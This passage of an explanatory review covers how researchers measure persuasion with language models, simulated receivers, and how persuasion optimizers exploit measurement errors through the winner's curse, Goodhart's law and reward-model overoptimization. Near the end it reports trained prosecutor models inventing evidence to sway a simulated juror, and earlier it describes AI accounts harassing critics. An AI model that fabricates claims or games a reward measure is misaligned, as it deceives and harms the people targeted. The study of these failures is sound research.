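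The tasks explain part of the difference. The models labeled the bills' topics fairly well, while Baumann and colleagues included tasks on which the average F1 was as low as 0.2. In a very large sample, poor model labels shouldn't make the more flexible corrections worse than human labels alone, since those methods can give the model's labels little weight. With few human labels, though, they may estimate that weight incorrectly.

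Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They tested the methods on four datasets and started at 200 expert labels because the corrections became unstable below that. For the bills, 125 labels were enough, perhaps because each of those regressions estimated a simple relationship with one variable, while these researchers estimated five quantities at once. On average, both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning beat expert labels alone, and design-based supervised learning usually did best. But on a misinformation dataset it did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

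Adding a model's labels to a human sample therefore doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Researchers can check by calculating the standard error with and without those labels. They should decide in advance how to choose between the two estimates, so that they don't pick the result they prefer.

### When a text has no single right label

All these corrections assume that each text has a correct label, at least in principle. Ludwig and colleagues advise researchers to ask whether any procedure exists, however expensive, whose labels they would trust. If no such procedure exists, a researcher could define the opinion being measured as whatever a particular model outputs, but then switching to a new model would change what the study measures.

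Nakamura and colleagues, who found that models and people tend to disagree on the same texts, propose reporting a range, with every ambiguous text counted as "not support" at the lower end and as "support" at the upper end. If 360 of 1,000 posts clearly support a policy and 80 more could reasonably go either way, support is between 36% and 44%.

People need to judge only a random sample of the texts for ambiguity. The researcher uses disagreement among several models to guess which of the other texts are ambiguous, then uses the sample to correct those guesses, just as human labels correct a model's labels in design-based supervised learning. Nakamura and colleagues advise calling a text ambiguous whenever a reasonable alternative label remains. Marking too many texts as ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary, but marking too few can make it exclude defensible answers.

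The range is useful only if fairly few texts are ambiguous. In the replication, the three coders disagreed on about 2% of texts when asked whether a campaign message attacked the opponent, and on about 70% when asked whether a speech used emotive rhetoric. If the texts they disagreed on were the ambiguous ones, the ranges would be about 2 and 70 percentage points wide.

The range for a change is wider than the range at either date, because the uncertainties add up. Suppose that at a second date, 380 of 1,000 posts clearly support the policy and 100 are ambiguous, so support is between 38% and 48%. Compared with the first range of 36% to 44%, support could have fallen by as much as 6 points or risen by as much as 12. Those extremes count all the ambiguous posts as support at one date and none at the other. If the researcher assumes that the same proportion of ambiguous posts should count as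 support at both dates, then support rose by between 2 and 4 points. That assumption is reasonable if the ambiguous posts are of the same kind at both dates, but it could fail if, for example, most were posts about frightened grandmothers at the first date and sarcastic jokes at the second.

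## Whether a model can tell that someone has changed their mind

A change in the total doesn't show which people changed their minds. To test a persuasive message, researchers need to know whether the people who read it did, and a model can help in three ways. It can label what each person wrote before and after the message, so the researcher can compare the labels. It can read a conversation and judge whether the person's position changed during it. It can also stand in for the person as the *receiver* of a message and predict how they would respond. Prediction is the cheapest of the three because it needs no participants, but it is also the hardest because the model isn't given anything the person wrote after reading the message.

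### Comparing labels from before and after

Suppose 1,000 people write about a policy before and after reading a message. Half support the policy at first, and 100 people then switch sides, 50 in each direction. A model labels 90% of the texts correctly, and its errors are independent. If someone hasn't changed their mind, their two labels differ whenever the model gets exactly one of them wrong, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If someone has switched sides, their labels differ when the model is right both times or wrong both times, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

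| | Labels differ | Labels match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed their mind** | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| **Did not change** | 162 | 738 | 900 |
| **Total** | 244 | 756 | 1,000 |

Of the 244 people who seemed to have changed their minds, only 82 had. Agreement, measured by kappa, is 0.80 on the labels of single texts but 0.39 on whether a person changed their mind.

Numerical ratings have the same problem. The *reliability* of a rating is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. If the ratings vary equally at both dates and their errors are independent:

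reliability of the change = (reliability of each rating − correlation between the two ratings) / (1 − correlation between the two ratings)

If each rating has a reliability of 0.8 and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, the reliability of the change between them is only (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.33. Most people keep roughly the same opinion, so subtracting one rating from the other removes most of the real differences between people but keeps the errors from both ratings.

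The model's errors distort averages much less. If all 100 people had moved from opposition to support, measured support would have risen from 50% to 58%, fairly close to the true rise of ten points. If the model makes the same error about a person both times, perhaps because it misreads their dialect, that error also cancels out. Two labels per person can therefore give a fair estimate of a message's average effect even if they are wrong about most of the people whose minds it seems to have changed.

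### Judging a shift from the conversation

Reading a whole conversation could help, because people sometimes say they have changed their minds. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 this way on debates between 166 people and a chatbot that opposed their views. It detected shifts in the participants' positions throughout the debates, though the shifts became less frequent.

The participants' own ratings hardly support this. On a five-point scale, people who debated a standard chatbot moved by 0.87 points on average, and people whose chatbot had their personal details moved by 0.93. But a control group that only read an opposing statement, and could search the web, moved by 0.75. The differences were not statistically significant. These averages include movement in either direction, so any inconsistency in someone's answers counts as movement, and much of the 0.75 may come from such inconsistency.

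Jiang and colleagues suggest that people were flexible during the debate and then returned to their original view. GPT-4.1 may also have mistaken hypothetical answers for shifts. In a debate about whether online platforms should check users' ages by ID, the chatbot asked what criteria an outside organization running the checks should meet. The participant replied that a well-vetted organization would ease concerns and listed some requirements, and GPT-4.1 recorded a move toward the proposal. Someone could give that answer and still oppose the proposal. Among participants who reported some change, GPT-4.1 labeled shifts most often after questions that pointed them to outside organizations or sources, at a rate of 83%. Yet these participants most often rated personal stories as persuasive.

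The validation doesn't show which explanation is right. Three of the researchers reviewed GPT-4.1's labels for 25 conversations and judged 90.2% of the labels correct. They were more likely to agree with existing labels than if they had coded the messages themselves, and nearly half of the turns were the chatbot's. They also checked only whether the labels fit the text, not whether participants would have agreed that their views had changed. Goyal and colleagues compared a model's labels with participants' own ratings and found a clear link, but they compared averages for discussion groups, not individual participants.

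### Predicting whether an argument will succeed

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their view give a delta symbol (Δ) to the reply that persuaded them, which leaves a record of which arguments worked. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested whether eight models could predict these deltas. They found 2,262 posts on which a direct reply had earned a delta without further discussion. They paired each successful reply with a random unsuccessful one to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs. Each model was given the post and one reply, and had to decide, in the role of the poster, whether the reply had changed its view.

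The models did little better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half of the replies had succeeded, so these kappas correspond to 54% and 59% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The even split also makes kappa equal to the multiplier in the earlier formula for measured change. If one set of messages succeeded ten points more often than another, and the models' error rates were the same for both, the models would measure a gap of only one or two points.

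The models made similar numbers of errors but different kinds, as these examples show.

| | Successful replies accepted | Failed replies accepted | All replies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-4.7, as the poster** | 38% | 27% | 33% |
| **MiniMax-M2.5, as the poster** | 57% | 44% | 50% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the poster** | 84% | 75% | 80% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer** | 24% | 17% | 20% |

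GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B also leaned toward rejecting arguments, while GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 32B leaned toward accepting them.

The last row comes from a second test, in which the models predicted as outside observers whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight found fewer arguments persuasive than when they had played the poster. With this small change to the prompt, Gemini's estimate of how often the same replies worked fell from 80% to 20%, although its accuracy hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster gives in more easily because the argument is addressed to it, much as chatbots tend to agree with their users.

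To find out what posters and models responded to, the researchers measured how features of the replies related to their success. The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature succeeded more often, and a ratio below 1 means they succeeded less often.

| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| **Links** | 1.16 | 1.11 |
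| **Words that differ from the post's** | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| **Definite wording, such as "certainly"** | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| **Lists and similar formatting** | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| **"We" and "our"** | 1.03 | 0.90 |

Posters and models differed most clearly on novelty, which helped with posters but hurt with models. Formatting had almost the same effect on both, although Chen and colleagues describe models as more responsive to it. Only the effect on models is statistically significant, probably because the eight models supplied eight times as many judgments.

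GPT-5.1 also sorted the replies by whether they appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. Purely emotional replies succeeded 42% of the time with posters and 24% with models, but with only about 60 such replies, the size of that gap is uncertain. Replies that combined all three appeals succeeded 57% of the time with posters and 66% with models. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to credibility, but the models seem to have accepted slightly more than half of all replies, which may explain part of the 9-point gap. Whether the post was about facts, values or policy made no clear difference.

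### Why a panel of models would share the error

Even the two models that agreed least with each other agreed more than any model did with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548. Accurate predictions can't explain this, because two models that were each right 59% of the time and made independent errors would agree on about 52% of replies, for a kappa of about 0.03. Nearly all of the agreement above that comes from judgments that the models share with each other but not with the posters.

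A majority vote over the models would preserve those shared judgments, as would a vote over several prompts. If most models give little weight to points that the post didn't raise, a panel of them will rate a novel argument as weak even when it persuades people. Rerunning the prompts would not reveal the problem either, because seven of the eight models gave mostly the same answers in three runs.

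A more charitable explanation is that the models' shared judgments may reasonably reflect which arguments persuade people in general, while each delta records one person's reaction. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. People who read the same three comments disagreed about which was most convincing, but each model tended to favor the same comments whichever person it was simulating. If this explains the result, a panel might still predict a message's average effect, even though it couldn't identify who had been persuaded. Chen and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the deltas, so it is unclear how much better a human observer would do.

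The deltas are an imperfect record too. Some posters change their minds without saying so, or only after further discussion, and these cases are recorded as failures. A delta can also mark anything from a partial concession to a reversal. But these errors would have to be very large to explain such low scores. If a fifth of the "failed" replies had actually succeeded, a model that judged every reply correctly would differ from 10% of the records and still have a kappa of 0.80.

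The scores are also weak evidence of how well a model can recognize a change of view that someone has already expressed. In a side test, GPT-5.1 rated how much the models' written explanations expressed a change of view, and its ranking closely matched people's (a Kendall correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order). Those explanations came from models told to justify a decision, so they were probably clearer than what most people write after an argument.

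### Asking people to rate their own attitudes

Persuasion experiments usually ask people what they think before and after a message, and compare the change with a control group's. In the standard version of the experiment in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before a debate with GPT-5, after each of the model's four messages, and at the end. Control participants rated one statement, such as "Social media are making people stupid", while discussing an unrelated one, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

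People who debated the statement they were rating moved further toward GPT-5's side than the control group did. About half of the people whose ratings the researchers traced barely moved. The rest moved a lot early and then drifted partway back, which a single before-and-after comparison would miss.

Self-ratings also have weaknesses. Moore and colleagues point out that repeated questions may lead people to settle on an answer and stick to it. Asking "how much has your opinion changed?" avoids this, but people may answer with what they think of the topic now. Asking what they would have thought without the message reduces this bias. Participants may also guess which answer the researchers hope for, and report a change to be helpful or deny one to seem independent.

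The wording of a statement can also bias people's ratings. Pohl and colleagues gave a random half of their 391 British participants a reversed version of each statement. On two of the three topics, people expressed more support when the statement was worded in favor. But the wording made no significant difference to how much their ratings changed after they read comments, so this bias seems to cancel out when researchers subtract the earlier rating from the later one.

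A control group removes any bias that affects both groups equally, but not bias caused by the message itself, for example when the message makes it obvious which answer the researchers want. Even so, self-ratings are a better standard for checking a model than another model's labels, because they come from the person whose attitude is being measured.

### Whether simulated receivers respond as people do

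A simulated receiver can be wrong about individuals and still be useful if it gets average effects right. The most favorable evidence comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, in which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to 70 survey experiments. The 476 predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters, and the correlation stayed high for studies published after GPT-4's training data ended. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the version later published in *Nature*, notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

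Bickley also notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. This need not matter for choosing between messages. If three messages really move people by 1, 2 and 4 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the order is right and the correlation is perfect. But someone deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost would expect about twice the effect it would really have. The correlation across 70 experiments may also overstate how well the model ranks similar messages on one topic, because some of that correlation comes from differences between topics. In a second archive of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

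Simulations can also produce effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Cui and colleagues in which models simulated 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

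A simulation can give realistic answers and still get a message's effect wrong. This matters because researchers often judge simulations by how realistic their answers are. Suppose people average 58 without a message and 62 with it. A simulation that gives 60 both times is only two points off each time, but it misses the four-point effect entirely. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested this with climate messages and 59,508 people in 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, three small, older models missed individuals' answers by 24 to 26 points, about as much as two simple regressions did. But the models missed the messages' effects by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. The comparison is demanding because the regressions were trained on the human data.

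Showing the models answers from similar people made their simulated answers more realistic but worsened eight of nine estimates of the effects. The models also exaggerated how closely actions follow beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's plain simulation. In a simulation, a message that changes what people say could therefore also seem to change what they do.

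Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The best model matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better on experiments it had not seen. That is a large gain in realism, but it doesn't by itself show that the model predicts effects more accurately.

A simulated receiver also needs a realistic starting opinion. When Pohl and colleagues gave six models each participant's real starting stance, five showed no systematic bias toward either side in their final stances. But all six changed their stances more often than people did, and by smaller amounts. When the models had to guess the starting stances from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six produced biased final stances. Some models' changes also depended on wording in a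 way that people's didn't. After reading comments about a universal basic income, Gemini 3 Flash lowered its support by 0.54 points when the statement favored the policy and by 0.05 points when the statement opposed it. People lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 points, respectively.

Realistic starting opinions are hard to simulate. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from Pew Research Center, reports that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. More information about each person can help. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations built from long interviews that reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a newer study in which such "digital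 twins" did not replicate the views of the people they were modeled on.

The choice of simulated receiver can change which persuader seems best. Moore and colleagues compared five recent models, as persuaders, with a program that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. With an ordinary language model as the receiver, the program ranked second of six. When the researchers added a map of related beliefs to the receiver's prompt, the program ranked first. On a proposition about internet censorship, the ordinary receiver's belief moved by 0.89 on a 0-to-1 scale after the program's repetition and by 0.003 after GPT-5's arguments. Moore and colleagues didn't test the program on people, but it seems unlikely to persuade them better than most of the models would.

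The researchers also built a receiver that stores explicit probabilities for related beliefs and updates them after each argument. With this receiver, bare repetition ranked last. A model judge rated its behavior about as humanlike as real participants' and much more humanlike than that of ordinary simulated receivers. But when the researchers compared the simulated receivers with real people who had started from similar beliefs, the new receiver's average error was 0.143, against 0.145 for the ordinary one. Its resistance to repetition is an improvement, but there is little evidence yet that it predicts people's changes of mind more accurately.

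Hullman and colleagues recommend collecting some human responses and using them to correct the simulated ones, much as a random sample of human labels can be used to correct a model's labels. Correcting an estimated effect with this method requires responses both from people who saw the message and from people who didn't.

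## How rewarding measured persuasion can reward measurement errors

A campaign that can measure persuasion cheaply can also automate it. A system sends messages, and a language model estimates from the responses how far opinion moved. The system uses that estimate as its *reward* and sends more messages like the ones that scored well, repeating the cycle. A system that selects or learns messages by how much measured opinion change they produce is a *persuasion optimizer*. Because its reward depends only on the estimate, a message that causes a labeling error in the desired direction is rewarded as much as one that changes a mind.

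### What the model reads in different loops

The cheapest feedback loops use simulated receivers. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to argue as prosecutors before a simulated juror. The reward was essentially the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) instead rewards each turn by the change in a belief that researchers read from the receiver's internal state. Campaigns may soon have similar tools. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, describes simulated focus groups with hundreds or thousands of artificial voters.

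These loops are fast, but they depend on models responding as people do, and models and people weigh some features of an argument differently. The prosecutors in the study by Wei and colleagues learned lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which may work better on a model than on a jury. The gains in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) carried over to two other receiver models, so such training doesn't only exploit the quirks of one receiver, though it could still exploit errors that different models share.

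Other feedback loops use data from individual people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn of a new conversation, a chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's belief most. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns in the 2026 US midterms used chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Using those records as a reward to train the chatbots would complete the loop.

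A third kind of loop would use a whole population's posts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) project that coordinated AI accounts may one day run millions of small experiments on social media, using engagement and replies to decide which messages to spread. Some of the parts already exist. Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents* describes a Chinese company that harvests data, builds profiles of people and deploys AI-driven propaganda.

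### Choosing the best of 100 messages

Each message's measured effect has two parts:

measured effect = true effect + error

Imagine 100 messages whose true effects, relative to the average message, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. The errors are also normal, are independent of the true effects and have a variance of 3. Measured effects then have a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning message has an expected measured effect of about 5.0. Its expected true effect is much smaller:

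true effect of the winner = measured effect × variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors) = 5.0 × 1 / 4 = 1.25

With a perfect measure, the system would have found a message with a true effect of about 2.5. Because of the errors, the message it found has only half that effect, and its measured effect is four times its true effect. Statisticians call this overstatement the *winner's curse*.

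Differences between real messages are often small enough for measurement error to matter. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people, or about 800 per ad. The ads' effects varied only slightly, and common theories of persuasion were little help in predicting which would work. If 800 people's answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, chance would typically move their average by about one point, enough to hide a small difference between two ads.

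*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested similar formulas on a different task, in which language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a set of test questions. When the researchers chose the version that scored highest of four on 16 questions, its real advantage over the average version was 1% to 51% of the measured advantage, compared with 25% in the example above. Loops that kept reusing the same 16 questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

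### Errors that a system can learn to produce

If all the error is random, testing the winning message on new people gives an unbiased estimate of its effect, here about 1.25. Testing every message several times before choosing is even better, because it also leads to a better choice.

But some errors come from features of the message or of the responses it draws, so they recur in every test. Suppose they account for a variance of 1 out of the 3. Retesting the winner would then give about 2.5 on average, and half of that would still be error. The table shows what happens when the system tests every message several times on different people before choosing.

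| Tests per message | Winner's measured effect, all error random | Winner's true effect, all error random | Winner's measured effect, some error recurring | Winner's true effect, some error recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5.0 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| **3** | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| **12** | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| **Unlimited** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

When measurement error recurs, half of the winner's measured effect is false even after unlimited testing. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a more extreme case. The data contain no random error, and the researcher checks the chosen treatment on separate data. But because the statistical model has the wrong form, it predicts a result comparable to the best possible one, while the treatment chosen using it achieves nothing.

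A system that learns to write messages can produce more measurement errors, while one that picks from a fixed list can only benefit from those already there. Suppose a phrase raises a message's measured effect by 0.5 without changing anyone's mind. One test would not reveal this, because measured effects have a standard deviation of 2. After 200 tests of messages with the phrase and 200 without it, the standard error of the difference is only 0.2, so training will probably start to favor the phrase. More data reduces random error but makes recurring error easier to learn. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

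For example, when GPT-4.1 labeled the debates studied by Jiang and colleagues, it may have counted hypothetical answers as shifts in opinion. A chatbot rewarded by those labels could learn to ask more hypothetical questions.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the better-known version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind this effect that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The last column of the table applies them to persuasion.

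| Mechanism | Why the measure fails | Possible example in a persuasion loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Regressional** | Selection favors lucky errors as well as real quality | The best of 100 messages is partly lucky |
| **Extremal** | Optimization produces cases unlike those on which the measure worked | People write replies unlike any in the validation sample |
| **Causal** | The measure relies on something that accompanies the goal but doesn't bring it about | Persuaded people write longer replies, so the system coaxes everyone to write more |
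| **Adversarial** | The system actively manipulates the measure | The system works out which words trigger a "for" label and gets people to use them |

Further optimization can help, stop helping or do harm, depending largely on how common very large errors are. In the 100-message example, the errors are normally distributed, so choosing from more messages still helps a little. With 10,000 messages, the winner's expected true effect rises from 1.25 to 1.9, while its measured effect rises from 5.0 to 7.7. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if extreme errors are common enough, the measure can be negatively correlated with the true goal among the highest-scoring options. They estimate that, with such errors, a measure that has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe only for choosing roughly the top half of the options, and that choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

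*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a similar result for language models trained with a penalty for moving too far from their original behavior. With extreme errors, such a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no real gain. Both results for normal errors assume the errors are independent of the true effects. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) relaxes this assumption and finds that dependence doesn't change the basic pattern when extreme values are rare in both the errors and the true effects.

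A wrong label can at most turn full opposition into full support, which limits the errors in measured persuasion, but they can still be large compared with the real effects, which are often a few points. Suppose two of the 100 messages contain a phrase that adds 10 to their measured effect. One of those two will almost always have the highest measured effect, about 11, but its expected true effect is only 0.3. If the phrase also irritates people enough to reduce the true effect by 1, the top-scoring message is worse than the average message.

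### Overoptimized reward models

The closest large body of evidence comes from the training of chatbots. A *reward model* learns from human choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers train a chatbot to raise the predicted score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested the effects of optimizing this score too much. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized answers against a small model, its score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

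When the system wrote *n* answers and kept the one with the highest score, a simple formula fitted the results:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* grows with the amount of optimization. It is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would write. α describes the initial improvement and β describes how quickly it reverses, so the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β. Larger reward models and more data gave better results. Random error like that in the 100-message example can't explain the decline, because with such error a higher measured score always means a higher expected true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

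Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of human data to the formula. The achievable real gain grows roughly with √min(K, log M), where *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons between answers. The smaller of *K* and log *M* sets the limit. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. If the same held for persuasion, further optimization in a campaign with few human reports would soon raise measured persuasion without raising real persuasion.

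These results come from experiments that used general chatbot requests and a model in place of people, so the exact formulas probably don't transfer to persuasion. The problem could also be worse than the results suggest, because a gold model may make some of the same errors as the smaller models where people would not. Gao and colleagues also note that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but current models are far more capable.

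A reward model scores text that the optimized system wrote, so the system can write whatever scores well. Measurement errors are harder to exploit when persuasion is measured from people's own replies, because the system has to get people to write the misleading words. Simulated receivers don't provide this protection, because they read the system's messages directly. Neither does a model that predicts which reply will persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues used such a model to choose replies, but they measured the final effect by asking people.

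### Hypothetical routes at population level

A loop that reads a whole population's posts could reward several changes that involve no persuasion. Each hypothetical example below starts with 1,000 posts about data centers, 400 in favor and 600 against, and a model that labels them all correctly.

The model might count opponents as supporters when they repeat a slogan. Suppose the system spreads the slogan "Data centers power our future", and 100 opponents quote it to mock it. If the model takes half of these posts literally, measured support rises from 40% to 45%. This error is plausible because *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how language systems can confuse using words with quoting them to object to them. More opponents would quote a more infuriating slogan, which might earn the system a higher reward.

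Critics might stop posting. If a fifth of the opposing posts disappear, support is 400 out of 880, again about 45%. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI accounts could be used to deliberately harass critics until they withdraw from public life. A system rewarded for the share of supportive posts could learn to do the same without anyone intending it, because messages that exhausted or frightened opponents would score well.

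People might also adopt wording that the model mislabels as support. The system could popularize the phrase "responsible data centers", and opponents might start writing "I'm all for responsible data centers, but not this one." If 50 opposing posts adopt this wording and the model labels them all as support, measured support again reaches 45%.

It would be hard for a system to learn any of this from a single trend. To compare two campaigns, it might run them in two similar communities and read 1,000 posts from each community before and after. The standard error of the difference between the two communities' changes would be about 3 points, so chance could easily hide a five-point artifact. With ten such pairs of communities, the standard error falls to about 1 point. The risk is therefore greater for a system that can run many experiments at once than for a single national campaign that checks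 a weekly chart.

### Performative prediction

In these examples, the system changes the posts, which also changes the model's error rates. Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general framework for such feedback, called *performative prediction*, in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines performative prediction as a shift in the data caused by deploying a predictive model. For example, applicants may change their finances to raise their credit scores, which makes the scoring model less accurate. The idea is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's argument that an authoritative economic forecast changes the activity it predicts.

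A change in the data may be intended. A doctor who predicts an illness hopes to prevent it, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, and a persuasion campaign is meant to change opinion. But opinion and labeling errors can change together, so a model's accuracy on posts from before the campaign doesn't show its accuracy on the posts the campaign produces. The paper describes *performative risk*, which evaluates a model on the data that result from its own use. For a persuasion loop, this means checking labels on responses to the messages the system is currently sending.

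Even accurate totals can be uninformative when predictions influence outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can match the outcomes they cause while explaining none of the differences between cases. For example, a campaign might send more messages to people with a low predicted chance of support until everyone's chance was 60%. A model that predicted 60% for everybody would be right on average but couldn't distinguish supporters from non-supporters.

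A false report of rising support can also cause a real rise. If a campaign publishes an increase that came only from labeling errors, some people may join what looks like a growing majority. A later survey would then find that support had risen, which could seem to confirm the original measurement.

### When the errors do little damage

A system rewarded for measured persuasion can't learn to produce measurement errors that are unrelated to anything it controls. The winner's curse remains, but researchers can correct for it by multiplying the winner's measured effect by the estimated share of variance in measured effects that comes from real differences between messages, as in the 100-message example. They can also test the winner again on new people.

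Light optimization also limits the damage from measurement errors. If 2% of messages contain a phrase that makes the model overrate them, a system that picks the better of two messages has a 4% chance of having such a message among its options, and a system that picks the best of 100 has an 87% chance. Hackenburg and colleagues chose among only 12 or 20 replies at a time, and people's own ratings showed that the chosen replies were more persuasive on average. Gao and colleagues chose among as many as 60,000 answers.

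The third safeguard is to make frequent corrections using people's own reports of their attitudes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected new judgments of the current system's answers and retrained the reward model on them. Overoptimization generally decreased over four rounds, especially when they also kept the old judgments, but no method eliminated it. The judgments came from a larger model rather than from people, who might correct more errors or introduce new ones.

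The correction has to be updated as the system changes, because reports about last month's messages can't reveal an error that the system learned this week. The people who check the results should also be different from those whose responses supply the reward. Hu and Tang removed the average bias in a loop's reported gain by comparing its first and latest instructions on 64 questions that it had never used for selection. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Even self-reports can become a poor target, because the system could learn to make the desired answer obvious.

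### Less persuasion than reported, but still harm

A system rewarded for measurement errors may persuade people less than one rewarded using a perfect measure. The system in the 100-message example achieved half of the possible effect, and the one that found the misleading phrase achieved almost none. Poor measurement can therefore partly protect people from a system meant to manipulate them.

Messages can do harm without changing minds. Harassment can drive critics out of a discussion even if their opinions stay the same. Officials misled by a false rise in support may approve a project that most residents oppose. A campaign may also pay to send millions of people irritating or false messages because those messages scored well, and an evaluation that measured only whether they persuaded anyone would miss that harm.

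## What experiments with trained persuaders have found

A system's persuasion score can rise during training because the system has learned to change people's minds, possibly by lying to them. The score can also rise because the system has learned arguments that work only on a model used in place of people, or because a model misreads what people wrote and reports a change in opinion that didn't happen. The rise alone doesn't show which of these occurred. Researchers have trained several persuaders and recorded how their messages changed, but only some of these researchers tested the messages on people.

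### Prosecutors that invented evidence

In October 2026, Wei and colleagues published the most detailed experiment on how such training affects honesty. They used 1,221 criminal trials from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), all held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor can check a prosecutor's claims against it. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The prosecutor spoke three times, and after each speech the juror estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the rise in that probability over the whole game, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

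Before training, the smaller prosecutor moved a stubborn juror, which started at 0.10, by 0.49 on average, and the larger one moved it by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both moved it by 0.86, to about 0.96. On the 100 cases kept out of training, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and nearly every game contained at least one. Against a neutral juror, which started at 0.50, 73% of games contained at least one invented claim.

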